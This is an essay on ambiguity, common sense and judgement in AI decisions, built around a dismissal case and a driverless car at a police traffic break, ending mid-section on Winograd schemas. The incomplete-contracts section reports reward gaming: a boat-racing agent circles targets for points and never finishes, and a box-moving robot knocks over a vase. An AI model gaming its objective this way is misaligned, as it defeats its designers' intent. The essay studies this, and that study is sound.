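# Ambiguity, common sense and the limits of AI in decisions that need judgement

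## Firing an employee and driving through an unclear scene as test cases

Software now takes part in many decisions that people used to make alone. Most of these are routine and can be settled by a rule and some data, as when a bank's system declines a card payment because the account is empty. In other decisions, the situation may be hard to read, the relevant considerations may conflict, or nobody may have foreseen anything like it. A case is *unclear* when the rules and data at hand do not settle what to do. People handle unclear cases with common sense, the everyday knowledge of things, people and norms that lets someone act sensibly without being told, and with judgement, which means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule fixes the answer. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have long disputed how far artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do the same, and what follows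 if they cannot.

Two hypothetical examples make the dispute easier to follow. In one, an office considers firing an employee. In the other, a car comes up behind police cruisers that are behaving oddly.

### A worker below target

An insurance office expects each claims handler to close 400 claims a month, or 20 a day over 20 working days. In March one handler closes 260. Company policy allows dismissal for output "well below target". The handler's four-year-old son spent part of March in hospital, and she missed six working days.

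A competent manager first notices that the handler was at or near target for two years and then had one bad month, when the boy was in hospital. She works out that the handler dealt with 260 claims in the 14 days she was at her desk. That is 18.6 a day, about 93 per cent of the normal pace, which the monthly total doesn't show. She asks how the boy is and whether he is home, partly because the answer bears on April and partly out of ordinary courtesy. Then she has other things to weigh. Colleagues took on extra claims, and some claimants waited longer for their money. Another handler had a slump last year, and the office kept him. The handler may have had a right to leave that she never requested. Dismissal now would hit the family at a bad moment, and everyone else in the office would draw conclusions from it. Few managers would dismiss the handler on these facts, but decent managers would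 start to disagree if this were the third such month and she had already broken two promises.

A performance-scoring program receives only a row in a table, with an employee number, a month, claims closed, days present and an error rate. The hospital is not in the row unless someone typed it in, and the table probably has no column for it.

Two cases in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings* show different ways for this to go wrong. A university's fundraising application picked likely donors and composed messages to them, but had no information about whether a donor had just lost a relative. A system for assessing life insurance risk had a record of a prescription for a nausea drug, but could not tell whether the patient was having chemotherapy or morning sickness. The article is some years old and rightly calls the limits of AI "a moving target".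 A present-day language model with the whole medical file would probably tell those two patients apart, but no model could account for a death that nobody had recorded.

### Police cruisers across the freeway

A car is doing 65 miles per hour in the middle lane of a freeway on a clear afternoon. Ahead, two highway patrol cruisers with lights flashing weave slowly from one side of the road to the other, and traffic bunches up behind them. There are no cones or signs, and the road beyond looks empty. Each time the cruisers swing left, the right-hand lane opens for a few seconds.

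Californians call this a traffic break. In ABC30's *Know the Road with the CHP* (2021), a California Highway Patrol sergeant explained that officers weave like this to slow traffic before it reaches a hazard, such as an object in the roadway, so that they or a colleague ahead can remove it. Passing them is illegal. The station ran the item because a viewer had asked what a swerving police officer meant, so evidently not every driver knows. A competent driver who has never heard of a traffic break can still work out that she should stay behind and accept a delay of a few minutes. Police officers do not usually zigzag across a freeway without a reason, the other cars are hanging back, and the gap on the right exists only because the officer is weaving.

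The software of a driverless car works from a set of tracked objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. In this scene, two of them are police vehicles with active lights, and one lane is free some of the time. Usually, a police car with its lights on is standing on the shoulder, and the right response is to slow down, leave room and go past. Here, the car should stay put. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which a driverless taxi run by Waymo tried to get round a traffic break in San Francisco on 6 November 2026.

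### How much of the decision people hand over

Delegation comes in degrees. A system may advise on a decision, make it subject to review by a person, or make it alone.

A program that only lists the handlers with the lowest output is giving the claims manager advice, and if she ignores the list, nobody is affected. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that the investment bank Morgan Stanley used AI in this way. The system suggested investments that might suit a client, and a human adviser decided which suggestions to pass on.

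Suppose the program writes the letter of dismissal, and the letter goes out after ten days unless a personnel officer stops it. The decision is still subject to review, but this time the handler loses her job if the officer does nothing. The default outcome is often a better guide to how much a company has delegated than the wording of its policy. On the road, the nearest equivalent is a person who sits behind the wheel while the system drives, ready to take over. Kelety noted that Waymo uses trained specialists in that role for freeway testing.

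At full automation, the system locks the handler's account and sends the dismissal letter with no person involved, or the taxi drives with nobody in the front seat.

These boundaries don't always hold. A manager who has followed the program's last two hundred suggestions without opening a file has let the program decide, even if the decision is officially hers. A personnel officer who has one hour for sixty letters is hardly reviewing them. Nobody can review a lane change in the second or two before it happens unless they were already watching the road.

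### How the systems reach an output

A scoring system turns a record into a number. Suppose the insurance office uses this formula and flags for dismissal anyone who scores below 0.75:

score = 0.6 × (claims closed ÷ target) + 0.3 × (days present ÷ days scheduled) + 0.1 × accuracy

The handler closed 260 claims against a target of 400, worked 14 days out of 20 and had an accuracy of 0.98. Her score for March is therefore 0.39 + 0.21 + 0.098, or about 0.70, and the program flags her. Her six days at the hospital counted against her twice, once as absence and once as claims she did not close. Probably nobody at the office decided that absence to care for a sick child should count twice. If the first term had compared her output with a target for the days she was present, her score would have been about 0.87 and the program would not have flagged her.

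Somebody may choose the weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) by hand, but more often now a learning algorithm fits them to past records. It takes the figures for former handlers and what happened to each, such as whether the firm dismissed them, and adjusts the weights until the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. A new handler then gets roughly the same score as past handlers with similar figures. The score will not distinguish hospital months from idle months if the old records do not.

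Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Given the handler's file and a request for a recommendation, the model produces one a fragment at a time, each fragment depending on the request, the file and what it has already produced. Unlike the formula, it can use a written note. A note such as "son in hospital, back on the 24th" may well change the recommendation, although no programmer wrote a rule about hospitals, because the training text includes many discussions of sick children and how employers ought to treat parents. The wording of the request also matters. "Draft the case for dismissal" and "what should we do about this?" can produce quite different answers from the same file. Without the note, the model has only the figures that the formula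 had.

A driving system has to act as well as produce an answer. *J3016* (2021), the driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include deciding where to go or when. Monitoring means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response to them.

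In a typical design, the software repeats four steps many times a second. In the traffic break, cameras and other sensors pick up two moving objects ahead (detection), and the software labels them as police vehicles with active lights (classification). It estimates where they and the surrounding cars will be over the next few seconds (prediction). It then compares possible paths for its own car on factors such as collision risk, the rules of the road and progress towards the destination, and chooses the best (planning). If nothing in the system represents the weaving as an order to stay back, a path through the gap on the right can rate very well, because it makes good progress with no predicted collision or illegal lane crossing. This can happen even if every earlier step worked perfectly. Some newer designs run much of this process through a single trained network, which makes it harder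 to tell at which step a mistake arose.

### Level 4 and remote assistance

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps a driver who remains in charge. At Level 3 it performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system still drives only under the conditions it was designed for, such as a particular city and range of speeds, but nobody has to be ready to take over. If a part fails or those conditions no longer hold, the system must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a set of draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular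 conditions.

A level specifies who is supposed to drive and who handles failures. It doesn't measure skill, so a Level 4 system can still drive badly. What the label requires is also somewhat disputed. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not.

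The help Smith has in mind is *remote assistance*, which is advice or information that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when it asks. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) distinguishes this from remote driving, using the example of a passing manoeuvre. If the distant person drives the car through the manoeuvre, that is remote driving, and the system counts as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the system can count as Level 4.

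A self-driving car and its remote agent may exchange little information. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of one such exchange in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

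Remote assistance is hard to place among the degrees of delegation. In Austin a person advised and the software acted, whereas the software in the insurance office advises and leaves the decision to a person. The remote agent was not an ordinary reviewer either, since he or she answered one question about one scene. In the traffic break, the agent might receive no question at all if the car's software classed the open lane as ordinary.

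### Where the two cases differ

Time is the obvious difference. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 95 feet every second, so its system must already have the information it needs or receive it very quickly. The claims manager has days to decide, so she can telephone the handler, look up last year's case and change her mind overnight.

The two cases differ more deeply in their aims. On the road, almost everybody wants the same things: no one hurt, the law kept and traffic moving. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Ludwick of Waymo pointed out that a driver should not cross a double yellow line and should not obstruct traffic either. Those rules conflict when a delivery truck has stopped ahead. A human driver would go round the truck, as Waymo's cars now do, and hardly anyone would call that wrong. In the traffic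 break, too, the difficulty lies in reading the scene, and a driver who knows what the cruisers are doing knows what to do. In the office, by contrast, everyone could agree on every fact about March and still disagree about what the firm owes a parent in trouble or the colleagues who did her work.

A car that mistakenly drives past the cruisers will soon meet the hazard or an angry officer, but a mistaken dismissal can go unnoticed because the firm never finds out how the handler would have done in April. The firm's records show only the dismissal, and if it trains its next scoring program on them, the mistake becomes an example to follow. The handler also has a stake in the reasons for the decision. She can ask why she was fired, and she will want to hear the answer from somebody who could have decided otherwise.

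For all these reasons success in one case is weak evidence about the other. A car that handled every traffic break in California would tell an employer very little about whether to let software dismiss people. Both cases nevertheless raise the same three questions:

1. Why do AI systems have trouble with decisions of this kind? The cause might be missing data, missing common sense, or something about judgement that calculation cannot supply, and each would call for a different remedy.
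2. If a system lacks common sense or empathy, what does that imply for handing decisions to it? Managers and drivers have both, in varying amounts, and they still dismiss people unfairly and drive past school buses.
3. Who is responsible when a machine fails in a case that nobody who built, instructed or deployed it had provided for? The candidates include the engineers, the company that runs the system, the manager who relied on it and the remote assistant who typed "No". It is also possible that nobody qualifies.

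## Ambiguity, vagueness, uncertainty and conflicts of value

People call a decision "ambiguous" for at least five reasons. An instruction may have several readings, or there may be no instruction. A word may have no sharp boundary, the probabilities may be unknown, or the considerations may conflict. Each problem has its own remedy, and applying the wrong one can make matters worse.

### Five reasons why a case can be unclear

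*Ambiguity*, in the strict sense, means that an instruction, sign or scene has more than one possible reading. Suppose the claims manager writes to her director about the handler's bad month, and adds that the handler would like Friday off for a hospital appointment. The director replies, "Let her go", which could mean dismissing the handler or giving her the day off. Similarly, a pedestrian who raises a hand at the kerb may mean "wait for me" or "after you". The remedy is to ask, and an email to the director takes only a minute. A driver can't question the pedestrian, but she can slow down and see whether he steps out, which also helps her find out what he meant. People can only ask if they notice that there are two readings, and researchers now test whether language models can notice this.

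Sometimes the *instructions are missing*. The office's dismissal policy doesn't mention employees whose children are in hospital. A driverless car may have instructions for a row of cones across a lane, but none for a row of rubbish bins that residents put out after a water main burst. A case is *unspecified* if nobody who built, instructed or deployed the system provided for it. Somebody then has to decide what to do, usually by working out what the existing instructions are for and what people would ordinarily expect.

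*Vagueness* means that a word or rule has borderline cases. "Well below target" clearly covers 100 claims against a target of 400 and doesn't cover 395, but there is no exact number at which it stops applying. "Heavy rain" is vague in the same way, which matters for a Level 4 car that may operate only in light rain. The remedy is to set a threshold, such as 300 claims a month or a specific number of millimetres of rain an hour. The threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, since a handler who closes 299 claims is hardly worse than one who closes 300, but everyone will know where it is.

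A fourth difficulty is that the *probabilities are unknown*. Nobody at the office knows how likely the handler is to return to her usual pace in April. A driver passing a parked delivery van doesn't know how likely a child is to run out from behind it. The remedy is to gather data, if there is time. The manager can wait for the April figures, and a car company can record how often people step out from behind vans on that street at that hour.

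In a *value conflict*, the facts are known but the considerations that matter favour different choices. The manager has to weigh the handler's family against the colleagues who did her work. A driver behind a cyclist on a narrow road has to weigh the cyclist's safety against the delay to twenty cars. More data won't settle either case. Somebody has to choose, and should be able to justify the choice to the people who lose by it. In *Positivism and the separation of law and morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) warned against hiding a moral quandary. He thought people who must choose between two evils should be fully aware that they are doing so.

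The handler's case involves four of the five, all except an instruction with two readings. Suppose the firm fixes only the vagueness, by setting the threshold at 300 claims. A handler with 260 is now plainly below it. The policy still doesn't mention sick children, nobody has learned anything more about April, and the firm's obligations to her and to her colleagues still conflict. The new threshold makes these problems easier to overlook.

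### Unknown probabilities and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Many later theorists thought the distinction made no difference to a rational person, who would act as if she had a definite probability for every event. The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard form of this view in a set of postulates about rational choice. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow those postulates nor wish to. Decision theorists have adopted his use of "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which differs from the ambiguity of an instruction with two readings.

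His best-known example, in its usual form, uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if her bet covers its colour. She chooses first between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | $33 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 | $0 to $67 |
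| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | $33 to $100 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

People commonly choose A and then D. Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers A to B must think black is less likely than red, which has a chance of 1/3. Someone who prefers D to C must think the chance of black or yellow, which is 2/3, is greater than 1/3 plus the chance of yellow. That puts yellow below 1/3 and therefore black above 1/3, which contradicts the first choice.

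Ellsberg nevertheless called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly", and said a simple decision rule could describe it. For example, a player who compared only the worst cases would choose A because B might be worth nothing, and D because C might be worth only $33. A defender of Savage will answer that choosing A and D is a mistake, because yellow loses under both A and B and wins under both C and D. It should therefore not affect either choice, and anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

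A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A program might give the handler a 50 per cent chance of recovering her pace because it has records of 5,000 similar handlers, half of whom recovered. It might also give 50 per cent because it has no records of similar handlers and treats both outcomes as equally likely. The manager could reasonably plan around the first estimate, but the second is a reason to wait. More data would help, just as drawing repeatedly from the urn, with the ball put back each time, would gradually reveal the mix of colours. For a one-off event, however, there may be no more data to collect.

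### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued about unclear cases for much longer than engineers have. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of standard instances, or people could not use it to communicate. He called the debatable cases around this core the "penumbra". They share some features with the standard instances but lack others.

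In core cases, deduction is enough. If vehicles may not enter and this car is a vehicle, then this car may not enter. For roller skates, the second premise is missing and the rule doesn't supply it, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether skates count as vehicles. Hart held that such a decision could be rational without being logically conclusive, and that the test of a good one seems to be some idea of what the law ought to be.

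The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a Second World War truck. Some local patriots want to mount the truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and neighbours who think it ugly object that the rule forbids vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is about as standard a vehicle as one could find. Yet it seems doubtful that a rule made for quiet or safety should keep out a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller objected mainly to the idea that language by itself determines a core, and did not much dispute the penumbra. Fuller thought that a noisy car is an easy case only because people can see at once that any likely purpose of the rule would exclude it.

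He added a second example, a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sits upright and snores gently. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, yet a sensible judge might well fine the second and release the first.

The handler's case is more like Fuller's truck than Hart's roller skates. Her 260 claims are 35 per cent below the target of 400, which most people would call well below it. The case is unclear because the policy is presumably meant for people who can't or won't do the job, and she can and does. A system that referred only borderline scores to a person might therefore never refer hers. The traffic break is similar, since the cruisers are clearly police vehicles.

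But Hart's side can reasonably reply that the truck is a vehicle, that the rule forbids it, and that the town council should grant an exception. This leaves exceptions to a body with the authority to make them. If everyone who applies a rule may first decide what it is for, people can rely on the rule less. A handler who met every target would not want a manager, or a program, to dismiss her for violating the "spirit" of the policy. So there is a case for letting a system detect that a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose without letting it decide which to follow.

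### Open texture

More careful drafting would remove many unclear cases, but probably not all. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for a kind of incompleteness that definitions cannot remove. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019) in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Speakers have never settled whether "cat" would apply to such a creature, because they never needed to.

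Vagueness differs from open texture because people know how to reduce it. They can agree, in Shapiro and Roberts's example, to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody knows in advance where the next doubt will arise. "Mother" seemed clear enough until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Shapiro and Roberts observe that words often depend on assumptions, such as that one woman does all three, and that a gap in meaning appears when an assumption fails.

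The "days present" column in the insurance office's records rests on the assumption that handling claims means sitting at a desk in the office, and its meaning was clear as long as that was true. If the handler had spent two afternoons closing claims on a laptop beside her son's bed, the firm would have had to decide whether she was present. Similarly, the word "driver" worked well as long as the person behind the wheel steered the car. When a word no longer settles a case, people can extend it, give it two senses or coin new words. Shapiro and Roberts point out that some open texture may remain afterwards.

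*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann failed to separate questions about what a word means from questions about what people can know, and that he seemed to think only definitions can draw boundaries. Many philosophers would also exempt words such as "gold" from open texture, because they think science will eventually determine what belongs to the kind. That exemption is little help with "vehicle", "present" or "driver", whose limits depend on human purposes. Still, open texture shows only that no rule book can cover every possible case, not how often uncovered cases occur, which a designer may reasonably care about more.

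### The regress of rules

An older argument suggests that even a perfectly drafted rule would leave some work undone. Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), described judgement as the ability to settle whether something falls under a given rule, and argued that general rules could not teach it. In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. To act on a rule, a person must settle whether the case in front of her falls under it.
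2. Suppose she can settle this only by consulting another rule about how to apply the first.
3. She must then settle whether the case falls under the second rule, for which she needs a third, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can consult endlessly many rules before acting.
5. People do act on rules.
6. So premise 2 is false, and at some point people apply a rule without consulting another one.

Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can exercise but nobody can teach. A physician, a judge or a statesman may know all the rules of the profession, and even teach them well, but make mistakes when applying them. They may lack the talent, or they may have had too little practice with examples, which Kant thought sharpen judgement.

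The reasoning holds, but it shows only that people cannot work out how to apply rules from rules alone. It doesn't follow that whatever ends the regress must be human, or even intelligent. A thermostat turns on the heating below 18 degrees without needing a rule about the meaning of "below", and a computer executes its basic instructions without needing further ones. It is harder to tell whether what they do is right for the case.

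Ludwig Wittgenstein took up a related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises him, if following a rule were only a matter of interpretation, one could make any action fit the rule by choosing a suitable interpretation. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the central passage, identifies his target as the assumption that understanding must involve interpretation. Wittgenstein proposed instead that people learn to go on in the same way through examples, correction and shared custom.

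The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. If she appeals to a general rule she learned at school, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

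### Machines that learn from examples

Kant's regress is a problem for writing a complete rule book, but a learning system doesn't work from one. Training adjusts it to many examples, which is close to how Kant thought people sharpen their judgement and how Wittgenstein thought they learn rules. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that rules are models of consistencies in behaviour, not the source of that behaviour. If so, a machine that cannot state its rule is no worse off in that respect than a driver who cannot say how she judges a gap in traffic.

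*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses Kripke's puzzle to argue that finite past uses never determine what a word means, so a model based only on past uses cannot capture its meaning. But a person's past uses are finite too, so the argument separates people from machines only if people have something besides past uses to rely on.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) suggests that a machine can produce the right sequence of numbers without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. Its software agents learned by trial and reward to use signals consistently, although nobody had stated a rule for them, and the paper holds that the shared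 task supplied a public standard of correctness. The rewards do look like a simple form of correction, but they change what an agent does without giving it any way to dispute the correction or offer a reason.

Engineers often face a version of this puzzle. Suppose the insurance office's old records contain no months in which an employee was in hospital. "Dismiss people with low monthly output" and "dismiss people with low output per day worked" may give the same result in every past case but different results for the handler. A learning algorithm has no basis in the records for choosing between them. A driving system has the same problem in a traffic break if all the police cars in its training examples were parked.

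Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), a set of course notes, uses the example of deciding what to ban from a park. If everything banned in past cases ran on land, had four wheels and could carry a person, someone who relied on those features would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. People avoid this mistake largely because they know what parks are for. A machine could avoid it if its examples were varied enough to rule out the wrong rules, so the argument doesn't show that learning from examples must fail. But it is a good reason to test cases in which plausible rules give different answers.

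### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

People often leave gaps in their instructions to one another, and these gaps usually cause no problems. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use contract theory to explain why, and why a machine with a stated objective may handle such gaps less well.

A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers accept that such contracts are routinely impossible. Nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a matter open until they know more. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

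Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. A reward function assigns a value to each action a learning system can take in each situation. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finished the course.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. The designer trained it in an empty room, but now a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function gives the vase no value, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention the vase either would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers say that her contract contains *implied terms*, obligations that come from law and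 custom although nobody wrote them down. Both sides rely on these terms, so a short contract can be sensible. A reward function has no courts or customs to fill in what the designer left out.

Adding "don't break the vase" would solve the problem only in this room. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a room in which the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, and nobody cares about the vase. In another version, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Because norms vary so much with context, they want systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count it against an action, rather than machines with the norms written in. Working out which of the countless unmentioned facts matter is a further difficulty, a form of what philosophers call the frame problem.

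The gaps also affect what designers should reward. Economists have shown that strong incentives for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid for each completed repair may invent faults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that in driving, speed without crashes or traffic offences is fairly easy to reward, but accommodating other drivers is not. A designer may therefore do better to weaken the reward for speed. The insurance office counts closed claims but not help given to a colleague, so a program that rewards only the count will tend to favour handlers who don't help.

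The contrast between the mover and the robot was sharper in 2018 than it is now. A present-day language model told about the vase would very likely advise going round it, because its training text supplies much of the background knowledge that a bare reward function lacks. But a system that can state a norm may still violate it in pursuit of a stated target. The mover also risks having to pay damages or losing a good reference, and a model faces neither risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest training systems to treat predicted condemnation as a loss, which might partly substitute for those risks.

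Norms can fill a gap in a policy only where people share them. Most people would agree that the policy on output should make some allowance for a child in hospital. They would agree much less about how many bad months the allowance should cover, or how much extra work her colleagues should have to take on. A system that predicted the community's reaction perfectly would predict this disagreement, and somebody would still have to decide how much allowance to make.

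## Common sense and whether current AI systems have it

A mover who walks round a vase that her contract doesn't mention is using common sense, and so is a driver who stays behind two weaving police cruisers. Common sense has at least four parts. *Physical knowledge* is about how things behave. For example, a vase will probably break if a heavy box knocks it over. *Social knowledge* is about what people want, feel and expect. A mother whose son is in hospital will be thinking about him more than about her claims target. *Normative knowledge* is about what people may and ought to do, such as staying behind a police officer who is blocking the road. A *sense of relevance* brings to mind the few facts that matter at the time. When the claims manager sees the figure of 260, she thinks of the hospital and not of the thousands of other things she knows about her office, such as its new carpet.

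A machine could store a great deal of physical, social and normative knowledge and still act foolishly because it didn't use the right knowledge at the right time. Researchers took some time to find that the hardest part of common sense to build is the ability to pick out what is relevant.

### Telling a machine what everyone knows

In the late 1950s, the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things. In *Programs with Common Sense*, he observed that programmers gave computers orders, whereas people instruct one another mainly by describing a situation and adding a few words about what they want. The advice taker would store such descriptions as sentences in formal logic and draw conclusions from them. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the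 immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told.

Suppose someone tells such a program that the handler's son is in hospital. If it already contains the facts that parents usually visit sick children and that nobody can be in two places at once, it should conclude that the handler may be away from her desk.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and that McCarthy had not given the objections enough consideration. McCarthy kept to his view and, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), applied it to expert systems, which are programs meant to embody a specialist's knowledge and ability.

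### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that they named the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules. Painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour, and moving an object to a certain place puts it in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden. The two rules logically imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

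The programmer can add a rule that moving a thing doesn't affect its colour, and another that painting it doesn't affect its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 such rules. A single default rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does would be much better. Classical logic can't express this default, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, and the default has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving an object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which a program can withdraw a conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

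The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the frame problem was part of a much larger problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, he imagined three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb.

1. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that fact in its memory but never infers that the bomb will come out with the battery.
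2. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes.
3. R2D1 can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

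Dennett's robot R2D1 fails because it can tell that an implication is irrelevant only by examining it. People must do something different. Dennett pointed out that making a midnight snack depends on knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and trillions of other things that the person making it never thinks about.

An obvious shortcut is to update only the facts that the plan is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and records the cup's new position, spending no time on the date or the teapot. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot now has the wrong position for the spoon, which is R1's mistake again. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to a decision,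 so nobody can specify the relevant facts beforehand. The computer scientist Drew McDermott countered that people also overlook consequences, and a machine need not do better. Fodor accepted that thinking must stop somewhere, but noted that this doesn't explain how to choose where.

The insurance office's scoring formula avoids the frame problem crudely. Its designer fixed in advance which facts count, so the formula involves no search for relevant facts and cannot take the hospital into account.

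### Dreyfus and the Cyc project

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, attacked this approach in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work. According to Dreyfus, Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, was convinced that a few million facts about everyday objects would be enough for common sense. Dreyfus thought that knowing which facts mattered was harder than storing them. To tell which facts matter, a program has to recognise the context, but it can do so only from features it has already selected as relevant. To select those it needs a broader context, and so on. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts", and it resembles Kant's regress of rules about how to apply rules.

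In his view, people avoid the regress because their skill and familiarity with the world make some things stand out, so they don't begin with neutral facts. An experienced driver simply sees the weaving cruisers as something to stay behind.

Dennett granted that many of Dreyfus's complaints were close to the frame problem, but he called it "everyone's problem", because anyone who thinks the mind is physical has to explain how a brain finds the relevant facts in time. He offered no solution. Still, if brains are physical and manage this, some physical process can do it. The regress is therefore a much stronger argument against explicit rules of relevance than against machines in general.

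Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the largest attempt to give machines common sense by hand. Its staff spent decades writing everyday facts and rules in a formal language. According to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, critics often attacked Cyc harshly for consuming huge resources and producing rather unimpressive results. As Dreyfus argued, stored knowledge is also of little use to a machine that has no mechanism for applying it to real problems.

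Language models acquired their everyday knowledge from text, without anyone having to enter it by hand. They also don't keep a list of sentences to update after each action, so the frame problem does not arise for them in its original form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue the wider problem of relevance still arises for trained networks. Researchers can at least test whether a model uses the right knowledge at the right time.

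### The Winograd schemas

In his 1972 thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils, demonstrations and reasons for refusing a permit.

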